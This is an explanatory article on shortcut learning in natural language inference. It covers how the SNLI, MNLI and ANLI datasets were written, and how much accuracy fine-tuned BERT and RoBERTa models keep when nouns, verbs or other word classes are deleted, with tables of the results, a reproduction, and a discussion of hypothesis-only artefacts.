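# Shortcut learning in natural language inference: why fine-tuned transformers still predict labels when sentence pairs lose their content words

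## Natural language inference, its datasets and the models fine-tuned on them

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) reported that models trained on the task still chose the right label far more often than chance after the researchers had deleted every noun, or every verb, from both sentences. This result was awkward because researchers have long treated the task as a test of whether a machine understands language. How to interpret it depends a good deal on how people built the datasets and what the models learn from them.

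### The three labels

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their writers an example that puts all three labels on one premise, the photo caption *Two dogs are running through a field.*

- **Entailment:** *There are animals outdoors.* Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so anyone who accepts the premise has to accept this as well.
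- **Neutral:** *Some puppies are running to catch a stick.* The dogs might be puppies and there might be a stick, but the premise settles neither point.
- **Contradiction:** *The pets are sitting on a couch.* Dogs that are running through a field cannot at that moment be sitting on a couch.

The contradiction holds only if both sentences are about the same dogs at the same time. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific paired with one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but the pair is neutral if there might be two. Always assuming that both sentences describe the same event does not help, because *Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court* would then contradict *I had a sandwich for lunch today*. Bowman and colleagues therefore had both sentences describe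 the same photo, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Entailment in NLI is looser than in logic. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave an early definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), and the version in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* is roughly as follows: a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. One of the 2005 examples pairs a text about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal with the hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, he could have died of his wounds in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair as entailment because no ordinary reader would take the text that way. An NLI label therefore records what people would conclude using common background knowledge.

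### Why NLI became a test of understanding

The argument that understanding language requires recognizing entailment and contradiction goes back at least to 2003. In *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues proposed detecting both as a minimal measure for systems that process text. Someone who sees no conflict between a report that no civilians died in a suicide bombing in Najaf and another that two did cannot have understood both reports. They treated this ability as necessary but not sufficient, because understanding a text also means knowing what the world would be like if the text were true. MacCartney and Manning took the same position in 2008, and *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) quotes their statement that mastery of open-domain NLI is a necessary condition of true language understanding, if not a sufficient one.

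NLI was also a practical way to test sentence understanding, because a system only has to pick a label. A translation system has to understand a sentence and then produce another one, so a bad translation may result from a failure at either step. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the one hard problem left in NLI is representing what the sentences mean, including their quantifiers, tenses, ambiguities and reports of belief.

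Condoravdi and colleagues also recognized that a system could do better on such a measure without understanding more, just as bleaching measles spots off the skin removes them without curing the disease. They thought NLI was safe from this objection because drawing inferences seemed to them part of understanding rather than a symptom of it. Even if that is true of the ability, it is not necessarily true of a score on a particular dataset, and the datasets the field came to rely on were created in an unusual way.

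### How people wrote the datasets

The first NLI datasets were too small to train a neural network, so Bowman and colleagues paid about 2,500 crowd workers to write sentences for a larger one, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. Each worker saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis, written to fit a label chosen in advance. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers then chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes, counting the original, became the gold label. About 98% of these pairs reached that majority, and 58% were unanimous.

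Photo captions are short and literal. Williams and colleagues kept the procedure but changed the premises. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The training data cover five of these genres. The "matched" test data come from the same five and the "mismatched" data from the other five. The pairs can be subtle. For the premise *I am a lacto-vegetarian*, a worker wrote *I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy*, and the gold label is neutral, though one annotator voted for entailment. Individual annotators agreed with the gold label 88.7% of the time, so nobody should expect a model to reach 100%.

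Workers asked to write one hypothesis per label fall into habits that leave patterns of wording, called annotation artefacts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, could often identify the label from these patterns without the premise.

To build the Adversarial NLI (ANLI) dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) still gave each writer a passage and a target label, but asked for a hypothesis that a trained model would get wrong. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability that the model assigned to each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people checked whether the target label was correct, and a third broke ties.

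One passage, for instance, defines a melee weapon as a weapon for hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to a ranged weapon. The writer's hypothesis was *Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat*. It contradicts the passage but repeats much of its vocabulary, and the model predicted entailment.

Nie and colleagues did this three times, each time against a stronger model. The last column gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa model they trained on the data from all three rounds plus SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

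| Round | Model to fool | Passages | Training pairs | Test pairs | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 73.8% |
| R2 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and R1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 48.9% |
| R3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on the same data plus R2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 100,459 | 1,200 | 44.4% |

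The same model scored 91.0% on matched MNLI. Some of that gap is by design, because the ANLI test sets contain only pairs that an earlier model got wrong, and a closely related model will tend to get them wrong too. A low ANLI score is therefore weaker evidence about a model's general ability than it looks. ANLI is useful for comparison because the earlier model would usually have labelled a pair correctly if the hypothesis alone made the label obvious, so such pairs would seldom have reached the test sets.

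Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled GLUE from existing datasets. It is a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard, and MNLI is the only one of the nine with three classes. RTE, another of the nine, combines data from four Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series that began in 2005. It merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailment", and has only about 2,500 training pairs.

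### How BERT and RoBERTa learn the task

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which take in a whole text at once and, in this task, output a label. Both are transformers, neural networks that compute a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, taking all the other words into account. Their training has two stages.

The first stage, pre-training, needs no labels. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a blank and 10% with a random token, leaves the remaining 10% unchanged, and has the network predict the original token in every case. To do well, the network has to use the words on both sides of the token. BERT also trained on next-sentence prediction, in which it received two stretches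 of text, A and B, and had to decide whether B followed A in the source. B did follow A half the time, and was otherwise a random piece of the corpus. Devlin and colleagues expected this to help with tasks about pairs of sentences, including NLI.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT had not been trained for long enough. They still trained the model to predict masked words, but chose new words to mask each time a text was repeated. They also trained for longer, used bigger batches and increased the amount of text from 16 to over 160 gigabytes. Dropping next-sentence prediction left performance the same or slightly better.

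The second stage is fine-tuning. The premise and the hypothesis go in as one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two sentences, so the network can relate any word of the hypothesis to any word of the premise. The vector that it computes for the front marker, *C*, stands for the whole pair. On top sits a small classifier, a matrix *W* with one row per label, which turns *C* into label probabilities:

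*p* = softmax(*CWᵀ*)

The softmax function converts the three scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In the smaller version of BERT, *C* has 768 entries, so three labels add only 2,304 new weights to the 110 million pre-trained ones. Training on labelled pairs then adjusts all the weights, old and new, to make the correct labels more probable. This procedure reduces the error on the training pairs but doesn't constrain how the network gets from a pair to its label.

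With this recipe the smaller BERT reached 84.6% on matched MNLI and the larger one 86.7%. By 2021, researchers had made the deletion finding in these encoders, which date from 2018 and 2019. Much larger language models have since overtaken them, and people usually give those a written instruction instead of fine-tuning them for each task. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) extends the deletion tests to eight large language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7.

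### Word classes and chance

Deleting all the nouns from 433,000 sentence pairs requires software that can find them, such as a part-of-speech tagger. A tagger assigns each word a class based on the word and its context, so it labels *run* as a verb in *they run* and as a noun in *a long run*. Talman and colleagues used the tagger in NLTK, a programming toolkit for language processing, with a coarse "universal" set of classes. In the caption about the dogs, *dogs* and *field* are nouns, *are* and *running* are verbs, *two* is a numeral, *through* is a preposition and *a* is a determiner.

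Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which carry most of a sentence's meaning. Function words, such as determiners, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions, mainly hold the sentence together. Some words are hard to place. The universal part-of-speech classes count *are* as a verb, although it does little more than mark tense and number here. The borderline case that matters most for NLI is negation. The NLTK tagger tags *not* and *never* as adverbs and *no* as a determiner, whereas Talman and Chatzikyriakidis count all three as function words, so it is safer to discuss these words by name.

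Accuracy on damaged sentences also needs a baseline for comparison. Random guessing among three equally common labels is right 33.3% of the time. MNLI is close to balanced, and Williams and colleagues found that always choosing the most frequent label scores 36.5% on the matched test data. With two labels, as in RTE, chance is 50%. An accuracy of 60% is almost 27 points above chance on MNLI but only 10 points above it on RTE, so comparing raw accuracies across the two would be misleading.

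### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on a benchmark without doing the task the benchmark was meant to measure. The term owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which collected cases from across machine learning. For example, an image classifier that appears to recognise cows may fail on a cow on a beach because it was relying on the grass.

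In their toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures perfectly by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, which showed that it had learned to use position. Testing on the original layout could not have revealed this, because all three rules give the same answers there.

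Standard NLI benchmarks have the same weakness, since the same kind of writers produced the training and test pairs by following the same instructions. Geirhos and colleagues mention a dataset of arguments on which BERT could beat chance by detecting the word *not*. They recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score just as well, though they add that neural networks can acquire such abilities. They also concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Nearly everyone would agree that stars and moons should be classified by shape. For NLI, the intended rule is whatever people do when they judge that one sentence follows from another, and nobody has fully described it.

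## How accurate models stay when nouns, verbs or other word classes are deleted

Talman and colleagues removed words that a reader would seem to need, such as nouns or verbs, and measured how often models still predicted the original labels. Accuracy near chance would mean that a model had depended on the missing words. On MNLI, accuracy mostly stayed far above chance.

### How the deletion works

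Once the tagger has classified every word, a script deletes all the words of one class from both sentences, leaving no gap or marker. Talman and colleagues made eight versions of MNLI this way, each without one class: nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, determiners, pronouns, conjunctions or numerals. For a ninth, they deleted both nouns and pronouns. Another five versions keep only certain classes, such as nouns and verbs.

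Here are three pairs from the evaluation data after the nouns have gone, with the label that annotators gave the intact pair:

- Neutral: the premise is *The had been found in a in the* and the hypothesis is *The that was in the was powdered*.
- Contradiction: the premise is *To be sure, not all are* and the hypothesis is *Every single is a*.
- Entailment: the premise is *The, or Where the?* and the hypothesis is *The of saving*.

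These three pairs are a random sample of those BERT labeled correctly, so they don't show how hard the average damaged pair is. A reader might still recognize the contradiction, because *not all* conflicts with *every single*, but it is hard to see how anyone could recognize the entailment.

Deleting the nouns removes 25% of the tokens in the evaluation pairs. Verbs make up 18% of the tokens, determiners 10%, adjectives 7% and adverbs 5%. These percentages are based on a total of about 323,000 tokens, which the paper's token counts imply.

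### Three settings

Talman and colleagues tried deleting words from the training pairs alone, from the test pairs alone, and from both.

- In **damaged testing**, the model learns from intact pairs and then has to label damaged ones.
- In **damaged training**, the model learns from damaged pairs and then has to label intact ones.
- In **damaged training and testing**, the same words are missing throughout.

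Damaged training removes nouns from the fine-tuning data but leaves the test pairs intact. A high score therefore means that a pre-trained network can learn most of the task from sentences without nouns and still perform well when the nouns are present. It does not show that the model can label nonsensical pairs.

A low score is also ambiguous when only the test data is damaged. The model may have lost information it needed, or it may have failed because the text was unfamiliar, even though enough information was left. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, addressed the same problem in models that predict the next word. They trained a new model on each kind of damaged text, so that the damage was no longer unfamiliar. Damaging both the training and test data does much the same for NLI, so it is the better guide to how much usable information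 the remaining words carry.

### BERT on MNLI

Talman and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT model for ten epochs, or passes through the training pairs. They tested it on the matched development set of MNLI because the labels of the official test set are not public. Its accuracy on intact pairs was 83.74%. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, after each kind of deletion.

| Change to both sentences | Damaged testing | Damaged training | Damaged training and testing |
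|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns deleted | 69.80 | 80.72 | 73.38 |
| Adverbs deleted | 72.41 | 80.21 | 75.69 |
| Verbs deleted | 73.96 | 81.40 | 76.30 |
| Adjectives deleted | 74.61 | 81.67 | 76.44 |
| Determiners deleted | 79.29 | 83.15 | 81.32 |
| Numerals deleted | 81.71 | 82.37 | 81.87 |
| Pronouns deleted | 81.98 | 83.27 | 82.65 |
| Conjunctions deleted | 82.75 | 83.09 | 83.10 |
| Nouns and pronouns deleted | 68.41 | 79.74 | 72.14 |
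| Only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept | 71.81 | 79.81 | 76.29 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adjectives kept | 61.90 | 75.54 | 68.20 |
| Only nouns, verbs and pronouns kept | 54.59 | 72.55 | 62.18 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 52.90 | 71.14 | 61.31 |

The table leaves out the version that kept nouns, adverbs and verbs. The paper gives the same figure, 67.58%, for that version in two of the three settings, which may be a misprint.

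When all nouns were deleted from the test pairs, BERT's accuracy fell by about 14 points, but it still labelled almost 70% of pairs correctly. Deleting any other single word class lowered accuracy less, and deleting conjunctions, pronouns or numerals barely changed it.

When the sentences kept only their nouns and verbs, BERT's accuracy fell to 52.90%, far below its score when only the nouns were removed. Restoring the adjectives raised accuracy by 9 points, and restoring the adverbs as well added almost 10 more. Restoring pronouns instead added less than 2. Adverbs are a small class to have such an effect, but the tagger counts *not* and *never* among them, and those words are strong clues to the label.

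BERT did better when words were deleted from its training pairs as well as its test pairs. Its accuracy without nouns rose from 69.80% to 73.38%, and with only nouns and verbs it rose from 52.90% to 61.31%. Talman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relied even more on artefacts when trained this way. That could be right, but a model would also improve because it had been trained on similar text. Fine-tuning teaches a model to use anything in the remaining words that predicts the label, so we cannot tell from the higher score whether BERT had found an artefact or legitimate evidence.

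Deleting any single word class from the training data lowered BERT's accuracy by no more than 3.53 points. Talman and colleagues suggest that BERT had already learned in pre-training to fill in missing words and relate two stretches of text, and that it combined this knowledge with other cues in the data. This seems plausible, since BERT was pre-trained on billions of words of ordinary text, nouns included, before it was fine-tuned on NLI pairs.

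Talman and colleagues also tested whether mixing different kinds of deletion would confuse the model. They fine-tuned BERT on the intact training data combined with the eight versions that each lacked one word class. On intact test pairs, it did better than the model trained only on intact pairs, scoring 84.09% against 83.74% on the matched data and 84.30% against 83.76% on the mismatched data. Talman and colleagues say that deletion can act as regularisation, meaning that it discourages a network from relying too heavily on details of its training examples. The gain is small, though, and the mixture has nine times as many training pairs as MNLI. If BERT made the usual ten passes through it, some of the improvement could come from longer training.

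### How much of the performance is left

To compare these accuracies with results on other datasets, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract chance from both scores and work out the percentage that is left, here called the retained share:

*R* = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

An *R* of 100 means that the damage cost nothing, and an *R* of 0 means that the model has fallen to chance. For BERT on MNLI without nouns, in damaged testing:

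*R* = 100 × (69.80 − 33.33) / (83.74 − 33.33) = 100 × 36.47 / 50.41 ≈ 72

BERT therefore kept about 72% of its above-chance performance when nouns were deleted. By the same calculation, it kept 81% when verbs were deleted and 39% when only nouns and verbs remained. When nouns were deleted from both the training and test data, it kept 79%.

Subtracting chance matters most when intact scores are low. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) tested BERT, GPT-2 and T5 with nouns or verbs deleted, as part of a wider set of tests. They divided the score after deletion by the intact score without subtracting chance. On MNLI, BERT's ratio was 0.83 without nouns and 0.89 without verbs, almost the same as the 0.83 and 0.88 calculated from Talman and colleagues' figures.

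Neerudu and colleagues found that BERT kept 0.84 of its RTE score when nouns were deleted from the input, nearly the same ratio as on MNLI. But BERT's intact score on RTE was only 64.1%, so its score without nouns was about 54%, on a task where guessing between the two labels gives 50%. After subtracting chance, BERT kept roughly 27% of its performance on RTE, against 72% on MNLI.

### The adversarial dataset

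Talman and colleagues repeated the tests with deleted word classes on ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled a trained model. They used RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on intact pairs from SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent, with the retained share in brackets.

| Test pairs | MNLI, BERT-base | ANLI R1, RoBERTa-large | ANLI R2, RoBERTa-large | ANLI R3, RoBERTa-large |
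|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 83.74 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Without nouns | 69.80 (72) | 43.7 (26) | 36.0 (17) | 32.4 (−8) |
| Without verbs | 73.96 (81) | 54.6 (53) | 44.7 (73) | 39.3 (54) |
| Without adjectives | 74.61 (82) | 60.2 (66) | 45.1 (76) | 45.0 (105) |
| Without numerals | 81.71 (96) | 58.7 (63) | 43.8 (67) | 45.1 (106) |
| Without adverbs | 72.41 (78) | 67.1 (83) | 49.6 (104) | 43.8 (95) |
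| Without determiners | 79.29 (91) | 69.5 (89) | 49.4 (103) | 45.0 (105) |

The contrast is clearest in R1, the only round where the model scored high on intact sentence pairs. Removing nouns lowered its R1 accuracy by 30 points, leaving about 26% of its above-chance performance.

In R3, accuracy fell by 12 points, slightly less than on MNLI, but this eliminated the model's entire margin above chance, which had been only 11 points. The low intact scores also make the retained shares for R2 and R3 unstable. In R3, a one-point change in accuracy moves *R* by 9.

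For the same reason, the figures above 100 probably mean little. Talman and colleagues suggest that ANLI's passages are so long that deleting the less important words helps the model find the essential ones. Deleting conjunctions in R3 raised accuracy the most, from 44.4% to 46.5%, which is about 25 more correct answers out of 1,200. The other improvements were all under one point. Sampling error could account for much of these improvements.

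The results fit Talman and colleagues' conclusion that ANLI contains fewer artefacts than MNLI and is the better dataset, but some of the extra loss of accuracy on ANLI must come from what its passages are about. Its first two rounds use Wikipedia passages, which are full of names and dates. Deleting the nouns removes about 28 words per pair in R1, compared with about 8 in MNLI. Deleting numerals lowered accuracy by 15 points on R1 and only 2 on MNLI. R1 has 3,510 numerals in 1,000 pairs, while the whole MNLI evaluation set, which is nearly ten times as large, has 4,233.

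They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the combined training data with every noun removed and tested it on intact ANLI pairs. The model scored 57.6% on R1, 40.3% on R2 and 41.0% on R3. The retained share for R1 was 60%, compared with 94% for BERT on MNLI in the same setting, so training without nouns evidently hurt performance much more on ANLI.

### Why the number of deleted words is not the explanation

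Talman and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy after training on data with a word class removed did not correspond to the number of tokens deleted. They checked this because deleting nouns removes far more text than deleting numerals, and could do more harm for that reason alone. Removing about 730,000 adverbs from the training pairs lowered accuracy by 3.53 points, while removing 1.37 million determiners lowered it by 0.59. Lexical overlap, the words that premise and hypothesis share, did not explain the pattern of scores either.

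They took the token counts as evidence that content words are important, but their figures suggest that some kinds matter more than others. When tested on damaged data, BERT lost about 6.4 accuracy points for every 10,000 adverbs deleted and 3.8 for every 10,000 adjectives. It lost 1.7 points for nouns and verbs, not much more than the 1.4 for determiners. These rates are a rough guide, because the first few deletions in a sentence may do more damage than later ones. Still, nouns seem to top the table largely because there are so many of them.

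A proper control would delete the same number of words at random. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, ran a comparison of this kind, though they did not measure accuracy. They measured how many bits it takes to transmit a dataset's labels to someone who already has the sentences. The sender and the receiver train identical models on the labels sent so far, and each new label costs more bits the less the model expected it:

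total bits = Σ −log₂ *p*(label | sentences)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct label before seeing it. The total is small if the sentences make the labels easy to predict. Perez and colleagues replaced all the words of one class with a placeholder and compared the total with the one from masking the same share of words at random. They trained their models on the masked text, so its unfamiliarity was not a problem.

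In experiments on NLI tasks, nouns were consistently less useful than randomly chosen words. This makes BERT's 69.80% accuracy without nouns somewhat less surprising. The labels of these datasets seem to depend less on nouns than on the average word, even though a reader needs nouns to know what a sentence is about.

### RoBERTa on the GLUE tasks

BERT-base was already an older model in 2021, and a stronger encoder might have depended more on the missing words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, repeated the experiments with RoBERTa-base on eight of the nine GLUE tasks. They deleted each of the eight word classes in each of the three settings, for a total of 192 combinations of task, word class and setting. The table shows the damaged-testing results for nouns and verbs, with the retained share in brackets.

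| Task | What the model has to judge | Intact | Without nouns | Without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 87.89 | 72.85 (72) | 77.61 (81) |
| RTE | Entailment or not | 70.04 | 53.79 (19) | 65.70 (78) |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 92.64 | 71.02 (49) | 87.41 (88) |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative sentiment | 94.61 | 87.27 (84) | 89.33 (88) |
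| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 88.73 | 82.35 | 85.54 |
| QQP | Whether two questions ask the same thing | 91.32 | 72.57 | 86.01 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 90.08 | 56.12 (62) | 85.54 (95) |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 64.05 | 17.75 (28) | 4.30 (7) |

The scores for STS-B and CoLA are correlations multiplied by 100, so chance is 0. The other scores are accuracies. MRPC and QQP have no retained share here because one label covers nearly two thirds or more of the pairs in each, so using a chance level of 50% would overstate how much the model retains.

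On MNLI, RoBERTa-base scored four points higher than BERT-base on intact pairs, but both models kept 72% of their performance without nouns and 81% without verbs. They also responded similarly to the removal of other word classes. When the same words were missing in training and testing, removing adverbs lowered RoBERTa's score by 7.6 points and BERT's by 8.1, while removing adjectives lowered them by 7.4 and 7.3.

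Results vary considerably across the other tasks. Models can still classify sentiment without nouns because the adjectives that express it remain. Accuracy falls most on CoLA, but the test is slightly unfair because deleting the verbs from a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical. A model that correctly rejects the altered sentence is marked wrong because the label hasn't changed.

On some tasks, much of the accuracy loss occurs because the model is unfamiliar with text that has words missing. When RoBERTa was also trained on pairs without nouns, its accuracy on such pairs rose from 71.02% to 82.02% on QNLI and from 72.57% to 84.17% on QQP. On MNLI, the gain was under 5 points.

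On RTE, the other dataset in this table that tests entailment between statements, accuracy without nouns is 53.79%, or 149 correct answers out of 277. Always answering "not entailment" would have got 146 right. So the finding that encoders keep most of their accuracy without nouns holds for MNLI but not for NLI in general.

### The 2026 reproduction

The 2021 and 2022 papers report one score for each condition and don't show how much it would vary between fine-tuning runs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the noun-deletion experiments on MNLI, fine-tuning each model three times with different random seeds. All eight average scores were within 0.6 points of the published ones.

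| Model on MNLI, nouns deleted | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, intact pairs | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| BERT-base, damaged testing | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| BERT-base, damaged training | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| BERT-base, damaged training and testing | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, intact pairs | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, damaged testing | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, damaged training | 85.6 | 85.8 |
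| RoBERTa-base, damaged training and testing | 77.5 | 77.7 |

Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis also worked on both earlier papers, so this is not an independent replication. The matching ratios from Neerudu's group are better evidence of independent replication. Together, the two checks leave little doubt about the MNLI numbers.

For ANLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the RoBERTa-large model released by Nie and colleagues on the damaged test files from 2021. Every score was within three points of the published one. Accuracy on R1 without nouns was 46.5% rather than the published 43.7%, which raises the retained share from 26% to 33%. The contrast with MNLI remains, but the exact figure for ANLI is less certain than MNLI's.

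In 2022, Talman and colleagues reported 47.29% accuracy on RTE when nouns were deleted from the training data, and the same accuracy when they were deleted from both the training and test data. As Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out, the model had probably labelled every pair as entailment, which is the correct label for 131 of RTE's 277 development pairs, or 47.29%. The below-chance score therefore does not show that training without nouns ruins a model even for intact pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's own three runs did not collapse in this way. Their accuracy averaged 62.9% when nouns were deleted from the training data only and 56.7% when they were deleted from both.

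The 2022 paper named RTE and CoLA as tasks on which training on damaged data clearly lowers performance. Most of the reported 23-point drop on RTE now looks like the result of a failed run, but accuracy does drop when the test data is damaged. In the reproduction, four encoders scored close to chance on RTE without nouns: RoBERTa-base (54.0%), BERT-base (53.5%), and two that the earlier papers had not tried, XLM-R-base (51.1%) and ModernBERT-base (48.9%).

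### What happens with function words only

These experiments always leave some content words in place, so they do not show that encoders can do NLI without them. The best-known conditions delete one word class at a time. Deleting the nouns from the MNLI evaluation pairs leaves about 55% of the content words, and deleting the verbs leaves about 68%. The versions that keep only certain classes all keep the nouns and verbs. Measuring how well encoders do with function words alone would require deleting nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs together, and neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper includes that condition.

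Researchers have tested word deletion on related tasks. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) describes a test for question answering that drops the content words from the passage. O'Connor and Andreas trained language models on Wikipedia articles after deleting some words from the more distant part of the preceding text. Keeping only the nouns in that part removed less than 15% of the information the models could use, while keeping only the function words removed considerably more. O'Connor and Andreas warn that their results are for next-word prediction and might look very different for other tasks.

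The results may well be different for NLI. In the nearest experiment, Perez and colleagues masked every noun, verb, adjective, adverb and number, and compared this with masking as many words at random. On SNLI and the second round of ANLI, masking the content words made labels harder to predict than masking random words did. On MNLI and the other two rounds of ANLI it had a smaller effect than random masking, so the remaining words, mostly function words, helped to predict the label more than a random selection of the same size would have. They also masked a list of 16 logical words, including *all*, *every*, *no* and *not*. On MNLI and the last two rounds of ANLI, this increased the number of bits needed to encode the labels much more than masking random words did.

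None of these results includes an accuracy that can be compared with BERT's 69.80%. The placeholders also indicated how many words were missing and where, which deletion does not. Still, function words evidently carry a good deal of information about the label, at least on MNLI.

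## First explanation: the hypothesis alone gives the label away

If the wording of a hypothesis reveals its label, a model can predict the label without the premise. Deleting words from the premise then doesn't lower the model's accuracy, and deleting words from the hypothesis lowers it only if those words helped reveal the label. On this view, BERT did well without nouns because the people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses had left clues in words other than nouns.

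### Classifiers without premises

Gururangan and colleagues tested this explanation by training fastText, a classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, on hypotheses alone. It had no premise to compare the hypothesis with, so it cannot have been doing inference. It still labelled 67.0% of SNLI test pairs and 53.9% of matched MNLI pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

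Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got similar results from a recurrent neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Nie and colleagues did better still by fine-tuning a transformer, RoBERTa, on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Input | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | None | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
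| fastText | Hypothesis | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Recurrent network | Hypothesis | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| RoBERTa | Hypothesis | 71.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa | Both sentences | 92.6 | 90.8 | 90.6 |

RoBERTa without premises still keeps much of its above-chance performance. The formula for the retained share gives about 50% on MNLI and 65% on SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that artefacts are enough to classify more than half of MNLI and two thirds of SNLI. This is slightly overstated, because some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If a classifier could identify some labels from the hypothesis and guessed the rest at random, it would have to identify 43% of the labels to reach 62.0% accuracy, and 31% to match fastText's 53.9%.

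*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) reports a far higher figure, 90.1%, for a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI hypotheses. Its SNLI figure, 71.9%, agrees with that of Nie and colleagues, but 90.1% is about what RoBERTa scores on MNLI when given both sentences. The most likely explanation is that the premises were still in the input, so 62.0% is the safer figure.

### The cues and the habits behind them

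Gururangan and colleagues looked for words that were much more common under one label than under the others, and suggested how each pattern arose.

| Label | Typical signs in the hypothesis | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | *animal*, *instrument*, *outdoors*; *some*, *at least*, *various*; short sentences | Replacing a specific word or an exact number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | *tall*, *sad*, *popular*; *first*, *favorite*, *most*; *because*; long sentences | Adding a plausible detail, reason or purpose |
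| Contradiction | *nobody*, *no*, *never*, *nothing*; *sleeping*, *naked*, *cat* | Negating the premise, or naming something incompatible with it |

Some of these habits may come from the SNLI instructions, which included the caption about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment, *There are animals outdoors*, contains two of the strongest entailment cues and leaves out the number of dogs. The sample neutral sentence adds a purpose, *to catch a stick*. Cats probably appear in false captions because many of the photos show dogs, and a worker can make a caption false by changing the animal.

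Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have produced some entailments just by cutting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is less informative in MNLI.

No single word helps a classifier much. Each of the five words most typical of contradiction in MNLI occurs in at most 7.6% of contradictory hypotheses. The classifiers must be combining many cues, most of them rare or weak.

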